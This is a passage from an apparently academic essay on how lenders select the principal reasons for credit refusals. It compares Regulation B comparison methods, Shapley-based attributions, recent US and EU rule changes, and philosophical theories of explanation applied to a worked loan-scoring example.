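Compared with all applicants, the applicant's main problem is missed payments, followed by card balances and short employment. The order reverses when she is compared only with applicants who were barely approved. Missed payments drop to third because 80% of the barely approved applicants also have them, compared with 25% of all applicants, so they do little to explain why she missed the approval threshold.

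Both methods would name the same features in a letter with three reasons, though in a different order, but they would differ in a letter with two. The first method would give short employment and card balances, and if she fixed both she would still score 54 and be refused. The second would give missed payments and card balances, and if she fixed those she would score 44 and get the loan. The first method also doesn't determine a fourth reason, because short credit history ties with all four 5-point features. The second method gives short credit history as the fourth reason, so it lists the same four features that the 10% size rule kept.

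The first method better answers the question "Why was I refused rather than approved?" because it compares her with people who were approved. The second identifies what is unusual about her application, whether or not that distinguishes her from approved applicants. Neither method tests whether changing a factor would change the decision, and changing the factor that either method ranks first would not get her the loan.

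### Models without points for each factor

The lender's score is a sum, so these gaps equal the Shapley values that a marginal method would give with the same group as the baseline. The commentary allows two baselines for a calculation that people now do with SHAP, and the choice of baseline can change the ranking of the reasons.

Lenders may also use any other method whose results are "substantially similar" to those of either comparison. This is hard to apply to a complicated model, because both comparisons assume that each factor has its own score, and a neural network doesn't produce one. Even the small lender that adds 10 points only for short employment combined with no savings account has no separate score for either factor. Until someone decides how to divide the joint effect, neither comparison gives a result that another method's results could be similar to.

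Researchers at banks have proposed doing this with Shapley values. Vijayan Nair and colleagues at Wells Fargo, in *Explaining Adverse Actions in Credit Decisions Using Shapley Decomposition* (2022), start from additive models, where finding the reasons is straightforward. They then extend the approach to models with interactions, using a Shapley value measured from a single reference point. Kariyappa and colleagues likewise used a single approved applicant as the baseline.

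Comparing a rejected applicant with a single approved one is riskier than using the averages in the commentary, because the lender could choose an approved applicant who shares a factor it would rather not mention. Averaging over everyone who narrowly passed makes this harder. These papers show how a bank could derive its reasons from Shapley values, but not how many lenders do so or what their letters contain.

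### What the lender still decides

In *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons*, Barocas, Selbst and Raghavan (2020) call both kinds of explanation "feature-highlighting", because each discloses a few features and withholds the others. They argue that such explanations are more subjective than they look and can give the lender unchecked power over what the applicant learns.

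One of their objections is that a feature in a model may not correspond to anything a person can do. Another is that the data alone cannot put different features on a common scale. The lender's points do not provide such a scale, because they measure how much each factor matters to the lender, not how hard it is to change. The applicant might open a savings account in an afternoon to remove 5 points, while removing the 10 points for short employment could mean waiting a year. Her efforts may also be wasted if the lender changes its model in the meantime.

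Barocas and colleagues also describe a paradox about autonomy. Reasons are meant to let applicants decide for themselves what to do next. But to choose the most useful reasons, a lender has to learn a lot about an applicant's life or make assumptions on her behalf. Disclosing more would reduce this problem but also reveal more of a model the lender may want to keep secret.

Regulation B partly limits the lender's discretion. The reasons must be true of the applicant and part of the score, and in the loan example any three-reason letter based on the accepted comparisons lists the same features. But the lender decides which comparison to use, how close to the threshold "slightly above" is, and what counts as one factor. Suppose it records missed payments by quarter, as four 5-point features, and the average for all applicants divides equally among them. Each quarter then has a gap of 3.75 points.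 The top three reasons become card balances, short employment and short credit history, and a three-reason letter omits missed payments even though their combined gap is still the largest.

### Changes since 2025

The CFPB once gave lenders more detailed guidance on complicated models. In a 2022 circular, it told them that they had to give specific reasons even if their technology was too complicated or opaque to understand. *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2023–03* (2024) concerned the bureau's sample forms, one of which has a checklist of ready-made reasons, such as an insufficient number of credit references. In it, the bureau stressed that specific reasons matter especially when a model uses data from outside the application, because applicants may not expect such data to count against them.

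The CFPB's *Withdrawn Guidance* lists both circulars as withdrawn on May 12, 2025. The National Consumer Law Center (2025) counted 67 documents that the bureau withdrew that day. In comments to members of Congress, the National Consumer Law Center (2026) argues that the bureau did not withdraw them on their merits and that lenders must still explain refusals made with AI. The center advocates for low-income consumers and so has an interest in this reading, but the text of the law supports it. The duty to give specific reasons comes from the statute and Regulation B, neither of which exempts complicated models.

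The CFPB's *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026), a final rule published on April 22, has since removed disparate-impact liability from Regulation B. Under that doctrine, a lender could be liable for a neutral policy that disproportionately harmed a protected group. The rule took effect on July 21, according to the legal blog Consumer Finance Monitor, and a court challenge will continue into 2027. The rule does not amend the section on reasons for refusal. But under the new commentary, a neutral factor that acts as a proxy for race is prohibited only if the lender designed or applied it intending to advantage or disadvantage people because of their race. A refusal letter that cites such a factor is therefore weaker evidence of a violation than it used to be.

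A second rule, dated May 1, 2026, will remove the reasons for denials from the data that small-business lenders report to the government (CFPB, *12 CFR Part 1002*). Applicants' right to an explanation stays the same, but researchers lose a possible source of evidence about which reasons lenders give.

### The European Union

European law has no equivalent of the two comparisons or the remark about four reasons. The General Data Protection Regulation gives people the right to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in certain fully automated decisions. The Court of Justice interpreted this phrase in case C-203/22 in February 2025. In that case, a mobile phone operator had refused an Austrian customer a contract costing €10 a month after an automated credit check by Dun & Bradstreet.

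The Court held that the company had to explain, concisely and intelligibly, the procedure and principles it had actually applied to her data. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step would meet this requirement. The Court suggested that telling her how far different personal data would have led to a different result could be enough. If a company objects that the explanation would reveal trade secrets, it must give the information to the data protection authority or court, which then weighs the competing interests.

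The Court's suggestion is closer to counterfactual dependence than to a ranking by size. It works for the refused loan applicant only if the lender considers several changes together, because no single change would have altered the result.

Article 86 of the EU's AI Act adds a right to an explanation of decisions based on the output of certain high-risk AI systems, including systems for assessing creditworthiness. This right can apply even when a person makes the final decision. The affected person can ask for clear and meaningful explanations of the system's role and of "the main elements of the decision taken". The Act doesn't define "main elements" or give a method for finding them. Since the phrase refers to the decision, a list of feature attributions for a credit score may omit some of the main elements, such as a loan officer's own reasons for refusing the loan.

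Article 86 was originally due to apply from August 2, 2026. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, published by The National Law Review in July 2026, reports that an amending law has postponed the duties for high-risk systems, until December 2, 2027 for uses such as credit scoring. Article 86 is in a different chapter from those duties, so one could argue that it already applies. But it covers only systems that the Act classifies as high-risk, and if the postponement includes the classification, applicants cannot rely on Article 86 before December 2027.

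## Pragmatic theories of explanation and the objections to them

Lawmakers have left "principal reasons" undefined, and philosophers have had similar trouble with causes. A forest fire needs dry wood, oxygen, something to light it, and nobody to put it out in time, yet people explain it by saying that someone dropped a cigarette. The problem of causal selection is to explain why we mention the cigarette and leave out the oxygen. The usual answer is pragmatic. People mention what they care about or what their listeners don't know, and nothing in the fire itself makes the cigarette more of a cause than the oxygen.

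### Mill, Lewis and Hesslow

John Stuart Mill thought the real cause of an event was the whole set of conditions it needed. He saw no scientific reason to pick out one of them as "the cause", and he called the way people do so capricious. *Explaining Causal Selection with Explanatory Causal Economy* (Franklin-Hall, 2015) quotes his explanation that speakers omit the other conditions because listeners will usually understand them without being told.

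David Lewis took the same view in 1973. He noted that we may single out abnormal causes, causes under human control, causes we think good or bad, or just the ones we want to talk about. He called this "invidious discrimination" and offered no account of it, because his theory concerned what makes something a cause at all.

In a survey published in 1988, Germund Hesslow collected the criteria that philosophers had proposed for selecting a cause, including whether it was unexpected, abnormal, the last condition to be met, somebody's fault or useful for controlling the outcome. Like Lipton's Difference Condition, his proposal selects a cause that is missing from the comparison case. For example, a forest fire is due to a cigarette when the comparison is the same forest a day earlier, and to oxygen when the comparison is a forest in an airless chamber. This reduces many criteria to one, but somebody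 still has to choose the comparison.

### Hempel's two senses of "explain"

Carl Hempel kept such choices out of his theory by distinguishing two senses of "explain". In the pragmatic sense, to explain something to a person is to make that person understand it, so the same account can explain an event to one listener but not to another. Hempel wanted a second sense that doesn't refer to a listener, and he compared it to mathematical proof, which is valid even if a student can't follow it.

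In this second sense, explanation is a relation between statements. The explaining statements include at least one law, and together they show that the event was to be expected. The lender's points table and the completed application explain the refusal because they entail it, even if the applicant can't follow the arithmetic. A letter that satisfied her but named the wrong features would explain the refusal only in the pragmatic sense.

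Hempel's distinction keeps explanation from depending on listeners' whims, but it doesn't solve the selection problem. Ten penalties entail the refusal, and so do many smaller groups of them. If the choice between these groups is pragmatic, his theory doesn't cover it.

### Explanations as answers

Van Fraassen (1980), in *The Pragmatic Theory of Explanation*, made the listener's question part of the theory. He held that an explanation is an answer to a why-question, and that a why-question has three parts:

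$$Q = \langle P_k,\ X,\ R \rangle$$

The topic $P_k$ is the fact to be explained. The contrast class $X$ contains the topic and its alternatives, so it plays the role of the foil. The relevance relation $R$ determines what sort of reason the questioner wants. "Why did the lender refuse the application?" can express several questions with the same topic and contrast class. If $R$ picks out scored features, missed payments are a possible answer. If it picks out events in the applicant's life, the answer may be that she lost her job. If it picks out the purpose of the refusal, the answer is that the lender wants to avoid defaults. Van Fraassen's own example is "Why does the blood circulate through the body?", to which one can answer that the heart pumps it or that the body needs oxygen.

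To say "$P_k$ rather than the rest of $X$, because $A$" is to make four claims:

1. $P_k$ is true.
2. Everything else in $X$ is false.
3. $A$ is true.
4. $A$ bears the relation $R$ to the topic and contrast class.

The word "because" contributes only the fourth claim. $A$ need not cause $P_k$, and no law need connect them, unless $R$ requires it.

The theory explains why people sometimes reject a question instead of answering it. An applicant who asks why the lender refused her rather than her sister has made a mistake if the lender refused them both. A question arises only if accepted background knowledge implies that the topic is true and the alternatives are false, and does not rule out every possible answer.

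It also deals with an old objection to Hempel. Given the position of the sun, one can calculate the length of a tower's shadow from the tower's height, or the height from the length of the shadow. Both calculations meet Hempel's standard, but only the first seems to explain anything. Van Fraassen replies with a story in which the shadow does explain the height. A nobleman killed the maid he loved, and vowed that at every sunset a shadow would cover the terrace where he had declared his love. The tower had to be tall enough to cast that shadow. A critic can object that the nobleman's intention explains the height, not the shadow itself. But the story still shows that the answer people accept depends on what they are asking for.

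Relevant answers can still be bad, so van Fraassen adds three ways to evaluate them: how probable the answer is, how strongly it favours the topic over its alternatives, and how it compares with other answers. An answer can favour the topic even while making it slightly less probable, if it makes the alternatives much less probable. In one of his examples, ten possibilities start with a probability of 9.9% each. The answer lowers one of them to 9% and the others to almost nothing, so that one stands out.

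These views belong to a larger position about science. In *Empiricism and Scientific Methodology*, a chapter of *The Scientific Image*, van Fraassen holds that accepting a theory requires believing only that it is empirically adequate, or roughly, correct about everything observable. In his view, explanatory power gives people reasons to use a theory, but no extra reason to believe it. He points out that Newton could publish his theory without explaining gravity, but could not have dispensed with consistency in the same way.

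### Kitcher and Salmon's objection

Philip Kitcher and Wesley Salmon argued in 1987 that this theory lets almost anything explain almost anything. Their objection needs four premises:

1. A why-question consists of a topic, a contrast class and a relevance relation.
2. Any relation can serve as the relevance relation.
3. A true statement that bears this relation to the topic and contrast class answers the question.
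4. An answer to a why-question is an explanation.

The following construction works for any two truths, such as that the lender refused the applicant and that her telephone number ends in 7. Let $R$ be a relation that holds only between the fact about her number and the question of why the lender refused her rather than approving her. Premise 2 allows this relation. By premise 3, the fact about her number is the only answer to the question. By premise 4, it is the only explanation of the refusal in any context that supplies $R$.

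Kitcher and Salmon also give a less artificial case, in which someone asks why John F. Kennedy died on November 22, 1963, rather than on another day that year. The relevance relation is astral influence, and the answer is a true description of the positions of the stars and planets, from which astrological theory predicts the date. They argue that an acceptable theory should reject this question, but van Fraassen has to allow it.

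#### Rejecting bad answers

One reply is to deny premise 4. The telephone number may answer the question, but it is such a poor answer that it explains nothing, and the rules for evaluating answers should eliminate it.

However, those rules are too weak to do this. They exclude an answer outright only if it contradicts accepted knowledge, and the applicant's number does end in 7. The test of favouring doesn't reliably help either, because it uses only part of the background knowledge. Van Fraassen leaves the choice of that part to context, and admits that he can't say much about how the choice works. Suppose the context keeps the statement "if her number ends in 7, the lender refused her". This conditional is true, since both halves are. It doesn't imply the refusal by itself, but it does when combined with the telephone number, so the answer gets the highest possible score.

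#### Rejecting bad questions

The better reply denies premise 2. *Empiricism, Objectivity, and Explanation* (Lloyd and Anderson, 1993) builds on work by Alan Richardson to argue that Kitcher and Salmon misread the theory. It quotes the statement in *The Scientific Image* that "no factor is explanatorily relevant unless it is scientifically relevant". Accepted science determines which factors are candidates, and context determines which of them are explanatorily relevant. Since no accepted science recognises astral influence, the right response to the Kennedy question is to reject it without evaluating its answers. *The Pragmatics of explanation* (Cani, 2016) likewise argues that the objection misunderstands the role of context.

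Calling this a "misreading" is a little unfair to Kitcher and Salmon. When van Fraassen discusses why an electrical conductor warped, he lets a request for the events leading up to it include "even spells cast by witches", because answers are evaluated later. This suggests that the relevance relation has no scientific restriction. The theory can include the restriction and is better with it, but van Fraassen did not apply it consistently.

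Lloyd and Anderson illustrate this with an example about cancer. Only one person in a group developed lung cancer, and Bill asks what in the group's smoking histories explains this. Jane accepts a medical theory on which smoking is relevant, so she answers that this person smoked two packs a day for twenty years. Dick believes that smoking has nothing to do with cancer. If he holds a justified scientific theory that says so, he is entitled to reject the question. If his only authority is a tarot reader, he cannot reject it and can say at most that he doesn't know the answer.

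#### Whose science?

This reply makes relevance depend on what a scientific community accepts. Suppose an earlier community had good grounds, by its own standards, for believing in astral influence. Its members would have been right to accept the Kennedy question, but many philosophers will want to say that they still had no explanation. Lloyd and Anderson answer that we can say this too, since our own theories exclude astral influence. They add that we cannot compare our theories with a list of the true relevance relations, because we have access to such a list only through science. They conclude that realists and empiricists will accept the same questions, give the same explanations and evaluate them in the same way. The two sides differ only over what makes a relevance relation objective.

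Kitcher and Salmon had anticipated that van Fraassen might restrict which relevance relations count, and they thought he would then have to give up his empiricism. If only some relevance relations are genuine, then a theory that identifies them has an objective merit beyond fitting the phenomena. Astrology doesn't support this argument well, because an empiricist can exclude astral influence on the ground that the positions of the planets make no observable difference to when people die. A falling barometer is a harder case for the empiricist, since it does predict storms, but the empiricist can reply that people also observe that moving the needle by hand doesn't bring on a storm. Whether every genuine relevance relation makes some observable difference of this kind is a question about realism in general. The objection therefore succeeds against a theory that doesn't restrict relevance,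 but it doesn't show that only a realist can supply a restriction.

### Railton's ideal text and Lewis's causal histories

Other philosophers accept that context shapes what people say but deny that it helps determine what is relevant. Peter Railton took this position in 1981 by proposing an ideal explanatory text, a complete account of how and why an event happened, including every relevant law. Nobody writes out such a text. Speakers instead offer explanatory information, and a statement contains it to the extent that it would help someone who had never seen the text answer questions about its contents. "Because you missed payments" contains some of this information, and the full points table contains far more.

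The ideal text need not show that the event was likely. In *The Fourth Decade (1978-87)*, Salmon credits Railton with seeing that Hempel required an explanation both to fit the event under a law and to show that it was likely, and that these requirements can conflict. A particular atom's decay may be very improbable even though it follows a known statistical law. Railton thought the law explained the decay anyway, because explaining an event means showing how it fits the patterns in the world.

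Salmon thought the ideal text supplied what van Fraassen's theory lacked, because everything in the text is relevant and only salience, meaning which parts deserve a mention, depends on the people talking. Lloyd and Anderson object that nobody can read the ideal text, so scientists have to judge what it contains by their best current theories, as van Fraassen recommends. This objection is strong for most of science but weaker for a system small enough to write out, such as the lender's program, whose text would consist of the points table, the threshold and the application.

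Lewis reached a similar position in 1986. He held that explaining an event means giving some information about its causal history, and that this information can be negative. If someone asks why a CIA agent was in the room when a dictator dropped dead, "coincidence" is an explanation, because they learn that there was no plot. Similarly, a lender could explain a decision by saying that no loan officer had reviewed the application. An explanation can repeat what the listener already knows, say too little or cover the wrong part of the history, but any piece of information can have such faults. Lewis therefore thought that explanation needed no pragmatics of its own.

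On both accounts, any true remark about how the refusal came about contains some explanatory information, even if it concerns a feature with 2 points. The program added those points on its way to 79, so an ideal text would presumably mention them, whereas Strevens's test removes them because the refusal doesn't depend on them. Philosophers who agree that interests only determine which factors are picked from a fixed set of relevant ones can therefore still disagree about which factors are in the set.

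### Franklin-Hall's causal economy

Franklin-Hall thinks that much of this choice doesn't depend on interests either. Scientific explanations leave out most causes, but in regular ways. For example, biologists who explain why a cell produced a protein rarely mention the machinery that every cell uses to read its genes. This regularity would be surprising if selection were capricious.

Franklin-Hall objects to accounts like Hesslow's that make selection relative to a comparison. Kenneth Waters, for example, compares the thing to be explained with other members of a population. On his account, a fruit fly's red eyes are due to one of its genes if the other flies differ in that gene, and to temperature if they differ only in the temperature at which they grew up. But people don't seem to have any population in mind when they explain a broken window by the brick that hit it rather than by the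 absence of a wall in front of it. A defender can say that they had one in mind implicitly. Franklin-Hall replies that this makes the account nearly impossible to refute, because someone can always find a comparison that yields the cause people picked.

#### The principle

Her alternative is that a good explanation delivers as much as possible for what it costs:

$$\text{economy} = \frac{\text{stability with the cited factors} - \text{baseline stability}}{\text{cost}}$$

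An event's baseline stability is the number of nearby possibilities in which it still happens. A nearby possibility is a way the world could have gone after a small physical change at an earlier time. To find the event's stability with the cited factors, we add the factors to any of these possibilities that lack them and count again. An explanation's cost is the number of ways the world might have been that it rules out, so vague and brief explanations have a low cost.

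Franklin-Hall compares the forest fire with a fire in a factory that normally keeps oxygen out. The following numbers are invented to show how the principle distinguishes the two fires. Suppose that in the forest, someone drops a lit cigarette in 10 of 100 nearby possibilities, the fuel is dry in 90, and there is oxygen in all 100. In the factory, there is a spark in 90, oxygen in 10, and dry fuel in all 100. If these conditions are independent and a fire needs all three, each place has a fire in 9 of its 100 possibilities.

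| Condition cited | Forest fires with it in place | Gain | Factory fires with it in place | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cigarette or spark | 90 | 81 | 10 | 1 |
| Oxygen | 9 | 0 | 90 | 81 |
| Dry fuel | 10 | 1 | 9 | 0 |

If the three conditions are about equally easy to describe, the cigarette explains the forest fire and the oxygen explains the factory fire, as most people would say. Citing oxygen adds nothing to the explanation of the forest fire because oxygen would have been there anyway.

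The same reasoning explains why biologists attribute sex to chromosomes in mammals and to temperature in turtles, although both need suitable genes and a suitable environment. A turtle egg might have been warmer in a slightly different part of the nest, and the turtle would then have been female. A mammal embryo develops at a fairly constant temperature, but it could easily have had the other sex chromosome.

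#### The principle applied to the loan

Franklin-Hall counts physical possibilities, but the 1,024 combinations of the applicant's ten penalties can stand in for them. The lender refuses 27% of these combinations.

| Features cited | Refused with them in place | Gain | Combinations ruled out | Economy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missed payments | 50% | 23% | 50% | 0.46 |
| Missed payments, high card balances | 80% | 53% | 75% | 0.70 |
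| The same two and one 10-point feature | 97% | 70% | 87.5% | 0.80 |
| The same three and any 5-point feature | 100% | 73% | 93.8% | 0.78 |
| All ten | 100% | 73% | 99.9% | 0.73 |

Under this principle, the explanation has three features, and no one has to set a cutoff. A fourth feature would guarantee the refusal, but its benefit would be smaller than the burden it adds. Short employment and short credit history are still tied as choices for the third feature.

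The length of the winning lists depends on which possibilities count as nearby. If each penalty were present in only one in ten of them, the winning lists would have four features, and all nine smallest sufficient sets would tie for first. Franklin-Hall uses the set of nearby possibilities to describe how scientists explain things, and takes no stand on whether it is objective. If scientists' habits determine the set, the principle may describe shared interests instead of replacing them.

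It also has trouble with abstraction. Franklin-Hall allows explanations to combine several features into one quantity and to replace an exact value with a threshold. "The applicant had at least 50 points" does both. This explanation rules out only the 73% of combinations that the lender approves and guarantees a refusal in the rest, so its economy is 1, higher than that of any list. Franklin-Hall borrows a cohesion requirement from Strevens to exclude contrived disjunctions, so she faces the same difficulty as he does in deciding whether all the ways of reaching 50 points are alike.

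#### The car crash

Franklin-Hall concedes that interests sometimes determine which factors an explanation cites. In Rudolf Carnap's example, an angry driver speeds along a wet road, hits a bump and crashes into a barn. A policeman blames the speed, a psychologist the anger and an engineer the wet road. None of these factors by itself made the crash stable, so the principle favours an explanation that cites them together. Franklin-Hall accepts that each expert gives only part of this explanation, and that practical concerns determine which part. The refused applicant's case is similar, because no single penalty makes the refusal stable. On her account, then, a letter that gave only one reason would be a partial explanation, and the lender's interests would determine which part it contained.

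### Presuppositions and norms

The choice of which factor to cite can depend on people's beliefs without being arbitrary. Schweder (1999), in *Causal explanation and explanatory selection*, accepts that explaining one event by one cause depends on what the speaker and questioner believe. She represents their shared assumptions by a reference class. She holds that every such explanation contains an implicit counterfactual claim, and that people select the factor they believe makes this claim true, given their assumptions.

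Suppose a loan officer assumes that the applicant only just failed. He might tell her that the lender refused her because of her short employment, which implies that she would have got the loan if she had been employed for longer. This is sensible given his assumption, but misleading because the lender would have refused her anyway. His assumption explains why he chose that factor, but it doesn't make the counterfactual true. On Schweder's account, someone who dislikes an explanation can therefore criticise either the assumptions behind it or the claim it makes.

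Expressivists about explanation give people a larger role, because they question whether relevance is something to discover. In ethics, where the idea originated, expressivists hold that calling an action wrong expresses an attitude towards it instead of describing a property it has. Allan Gibbard extended this view to rationality, holding that calling an action rational expresses acceptance of norms that permit it. Similarly, an expressivist about explanation holds that calling a factor relevant expresses acceptance of norms that permit citing it in answer to the question.

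This need not make every answer equally good. Norms can require people to reject an answer that satisfies them, or to accept one they dislike. An applicant who believes that the lender refused her because of her star sign may be content with that explanation, but the norms of science still forbid it. The expressivist, like van Fraassen's defenders, rejects premise 2 of Kitcher and Salmon's argument, but does so because we accept norms that exclude relations like astral influence. We can defend those norms by pointing to how well they help people predict and control what happens.

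Prediction and control can favour different norms. The telephone box on the lender's form predicts refusals as well as a recent move does, but leaving it blank would not help anyone avoid a refusal. An expressivist therefore has to decide which aim takes priority before using the norms to determine whether the box is relevant. That decision depends on human purposes, but on purposes that people share and can argue about rather than on what one listener happens to want.

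### Three roles for interests

The word "pragmatic" covers three roles that interests can play in an explanation, and Kitcher and Salmon's objection applies to only one of them.

People's interests can determine which question they ask. An explanation of the applicant's score differs from an explanation of the decision to refuse her, but each is correct or incorrect regardless of who asks for it. Hempel could accept this as easily as van Fraassen could, since a theory of explanation doesn't have to determine what people should be curious about.

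Interests can also determine which factors an explanation mentions from a fixed set of relevant ones. Eight of the applicant's features can affect the refusal, and a lender that lists only four omits factors that she may not need. Mill, Lewis, Railton and Salmon allow for this selection, and Franklin-Hall tries to reduce it. Omitting relevant factors can mislead an applicant, but it cannot make an irrelevant factor relevant.

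Finally, interests can determine what counts as relevant. In that case, the applicant's telephone number could become a reason for the refusal just because somebody decided to treat it as one. Kitcher and Salmon's construction shows the problem with leaving such decisions unconstrained. Van Fraassen's defenders constrain them with accepted science, realists with facts about the world, and expressivists with norms.

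Van Fraassen's notation makes it hard to distinguish choosing a question from settling what is relevant, because $R$ is part of the question. An applicant who asks about events in her life instead of scored features changes $R$ harmlessly, but formally, someone who asks about astral influence does the same. One way to distinguish them is to check whether the answer implies anything, beyond the choice of $R$, that could be false. "Because you lost your job" implies that losing the job led to the missed payments, which her bank records could disprove. If her telephone number is relevant only because someone defined $R$ to include it, then once we know the number, no further fact about the lender or the applicant could show that the answer is wrong.

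## Do the criteria for attributions rest on pragmatic choices?

The refused loan gives critics of relevance criteria plenty of material. From one application and one points table, the criteria have produced lists of one, three, four, five, eight and ten features. Recording missed payments by quarter was enough to move them from first place to nowhere in the top three. A critic could argue that such lists reflect the explainer's interests more than the model:

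1. Every relevance criterion needs settings, such as an explanandum, a baseline or distribution, a division into features, a cutoff and a way to break ties.
2. The model and the input do not fix all of these settings.
3. Someone's interests fix the rest.
4. Relevance that depends on interests in this way faces Kitcher and Salmon's objection to pragmatic theories, that almost anything could then explain almost anything.

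### What the settings do

The criteria need settings, but some need more than others. Finding the features that belong to at least one minimal sufficient set requires only a decision to explain, a list of features and a range of possible inputs. For the loan, this gives eight features without a baseline, cutoff or tie-break. A lender that wants only four features has to add more settings.

The settings can play any of the three roles that interests play in explanations: they can determine the question (Q), trim the answer (T) or determine what counts as relevant (R). Kitcher and Salmon's objection applies only to R.

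| Criterion | Explanandum | Baseline or distribution | Division into features | Cutoff | Tie-break |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Size | Q | Q, or R if correlated features share credit | T or R | T: number or share | T |
| Sufficiency | Q | R: which inputs are possible | T or R | T: required precision | T: which minimal set |
| Counterfactual dependence | Q | R: which changes to allow | T or R | T: degree of responsibility | T |
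| Statistical detectability | Q | R: reference class or replacement values | T or R | T: significance level or minimum effect | None |
| Relevance to the person | Q | Q: the foil | T or R | T: cost of each reason | T |

Most entries are Q or T, but the critic can point to two columns that contain R. In the baseline or distribution column, a conditional attribution credits the box for a new telephone number, even though it carries no points. A search limited to changes people can make never tests ethnicity. A significance test can keep a rare application channel worth 2 points and drop missed payments worth 20.

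Splitting a feature usually only narrows the explanation, but merging features can make an irrelevant one look relevant. Suppose the lender combines loan purpose and a recent move into "change of circumstances", worth 7 points. The combined feature can turn an approval into a refusal, so it belongs to some minimal sufficient set. Loan purpose is now part of the explanation, although it never changes a decision on its own.

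### A complete description of the model

A complete description of the model would need none of these settings. Adrian Erasmus, Tyler Brunet and Eyal Fisher argued in 2021 that Hempel's theory and three other standard theories of explanation apply to neural networks just as they do to natural phenomena. They held that a complex explanation is harder to follow but is still an explanation. In a passage Páez quotes in *Axe the X in XAI*, they explain an image classification by listing all the network's weights and connections, the rule that it picks the most probable class, and the values in the image, and then deducing the classification from these.

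Páez thinks this fails, partly because many different sets of weights fit the same data equally well, so nobody can verify which set produced the output. This reason is unconvincing, because whoever runs the network has its weights, even if the training data would have allowed others. He argues more convincingly that Hempel's laws had to be general, whereas a list of weights describes one particular artifact. Schuster and Boge (2025), in *How can we trust opaque systems?*, also doubt that a network instantiates a law.

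The critic does not have to take a side in this dispute. A complete description avoids the settings only because it does not select among the factors. It gives an applicant all ten penalties, or the user of a neural network millions of weights.

Páez would rather give up the word "explanation" here and aim for understanding, which he treats as an ability to use information, such as to predict what a system would do in other circumstances, to fix it or even to game it. The right settings then depend on the user, but researchers can test whether they work. He reports an experiment by van der Waa and colleagues in which participants who saw only counterfactual cases were no better than people who saw no explanation at identifying the factor behind a system's advice or predicting its advice in new situations. Participants who saw rules were better at identifying the factor but not at predicting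 new advice.

Páez accepts that the simplified models people learn from are strictly false, and asks only that they be true enough for the purpose. What counts as true enough depends heavily on that purpose. If a coin flip decides each penalty, the rule "refuse anyone with both missed payments and high card balances" gives the right decision for 88% of possible applicants. That might satisfy someone who wants a rough idea of how the lender decides. But the rule also implies that the refused applicant would get the loan if she paid down her cards, when she would actually score 64 and be refused again.

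### Causes or mathematics

Erasmus and his colleagues treat the operations inside a network as causal processes. Buijsman, in *Machine Learning models as Mathematics*, thinks this is a mistake. A machine-learning model approximates a mathematical function, and the same software can run on many computers without being identical to the physical events in any of them. He therefore replaces causation with counterfactual dependence, which anyone can test by running the program on a different input, if the program has no bugs and the hardware works.

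For the loan, the causal and mathematical views give the same results. On both views, removing missed payments leaves a score of 59, regardless of who asks. The best reason to think attributions can be objective despite their settings is that once someone has specified which inputs to change, the function determines the answer.

The function doesn't determine which dependence to ask about. Buijsman points out that one can also ask why training produced this function rather than another. Some facial recognition systems were much less accurate for people with darker skin because most of the training data showed people with light skin. No attribution to the pixels of a single photograph would reveal this. Explanations of the output and of the training can both be correct, because they answer different questions.

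### The variables problem

Counterfactual dependence holds between variables, so someone has to choose the variables. In earlier work, Buijsman applied James Woodward's manipulationist theory to AI. On this theory, an explanation gives a generalization that correctly describes how the outcome would change if we changed some variable. Buijsman argued that one explanation is deeper than another if its generalization lets us answer more of these what-if questions accurately, a measure defined without reference to anyone's interests.

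More abstract variables often make an explanation better. Suppose a pigeon that has learned to peck at anything red pecks at a scarlet card. "Because the card was red" is a better explanation than "because it was scarlet", since it also correctly covers cards in other shades of red.

Franklin-Hall showed that abstraction can go too far. In one example, a pigeon pecks when it is shown anything red, given food, tickled on the chin, or given an electrical signal to its brain. If "something stimulating" means any of these, then "because it received something stimulating" covers more cases than "because the card was red", but it is a worse explanation. Interventionists such as Woodward therefore need a way to exclude such variables, and Franklin-Hall calls this the variables problem.

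Buijsman adopted the philosopher Thomas Blanchard's solution of preferring abstract variables only if they don't introduce alternatives irrelevant to the actual case. When the card is red, adding or removing food makes no difference to the pecking, so a variable that lumps red and food together is not specific enough. Shades of red aren't independent alternatives in this way, because a card can't become crimson all over and stay scarlet, so "red" meets the condition.

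The same rule helps with the explanation "the applicant had at least 50 points", which was too abstract to be useful but difficult for Strevens and Franklin-Hall to exclude. Having at least 50 points means having all the penalties in at least one of the 25 minimal sufficient sets. The applicant has the four largest penalties, and as long as these remain, adding or removing the others makes no difference to the refusal. On a natural reading of Blanchard's rule, the four penalties therefore explain the refusal better than the total does.

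However, each of the 25 sets passes the same test. None of them contains another, so none is more abstract than another, and the rule cannot choose between them. The rule also treats the total as a combination of separate penalties only because the ten features are already the variables. An engineer reading the lender's program could treat the running total as a single variable, and then "at least 50 points" would not combine separate penalties. Objective measures can narrow the choice of variables only after someone has supplied an initial list.

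### Conventions and robustness

When the model leaves a setting open, a convention can decide it instead of the person giving the explanation. For example, Regulation B's commentary describes two acceptable comparison groups for choosing the reasons for a refusal. The officials who wrote it had their own purposes, but a lender cannot change the groups from one applicant to the next. The convention is only partial, because lenders can still choose between the two groups. Conventions are especially suitable for cutoffs and ties, where using the same rule often matters more than which rule is used.

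Another option is to trust only results that hold across several methods. Schuster and Boge make this precise for two methods that explain the same prediction $z$ and have the same goal:

$$d\bigl(X(z),\ \phi(\hat{X}(z))\bigr) < \varepsilon$$

Here $X(z)$ and $\hat{X}(z)$ are the two explanations, $\phi$ converts one into a form comparable with the other, $d$ is the distance between them, and $\varepsilon$ is the largest acceptable distance, which the context determines.

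Regulation B's two comparisons can serve as the two methods. When each gap is divided by its total, the two lists assign 23% of the shares differently. They count as the same explanation with a tolerance of 0.25 but not with one of 0.2. Requiring robustness therefore replaces the choice of a baseline with the choice of a tolerance. This is still an improvement, because anyone can see how far apart the lists are, and a tolerance fixed in advance is harder to adjust to suit the result.

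Schuster and Boge require more than agreement between methods, since methods can agree and all be wrong. Each method must also give similar explanations for similar cases and different explanations for different ones. They cite an example from the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin in which two completely different predictions received nearly identical saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that matter most. A user who saw only one of the maps might have found it convincing. Schuster and Boge acknowledge that the studies they cite show only that failing these tests undermines trust. Researchers still need to find out how often explanations that pass are correct.

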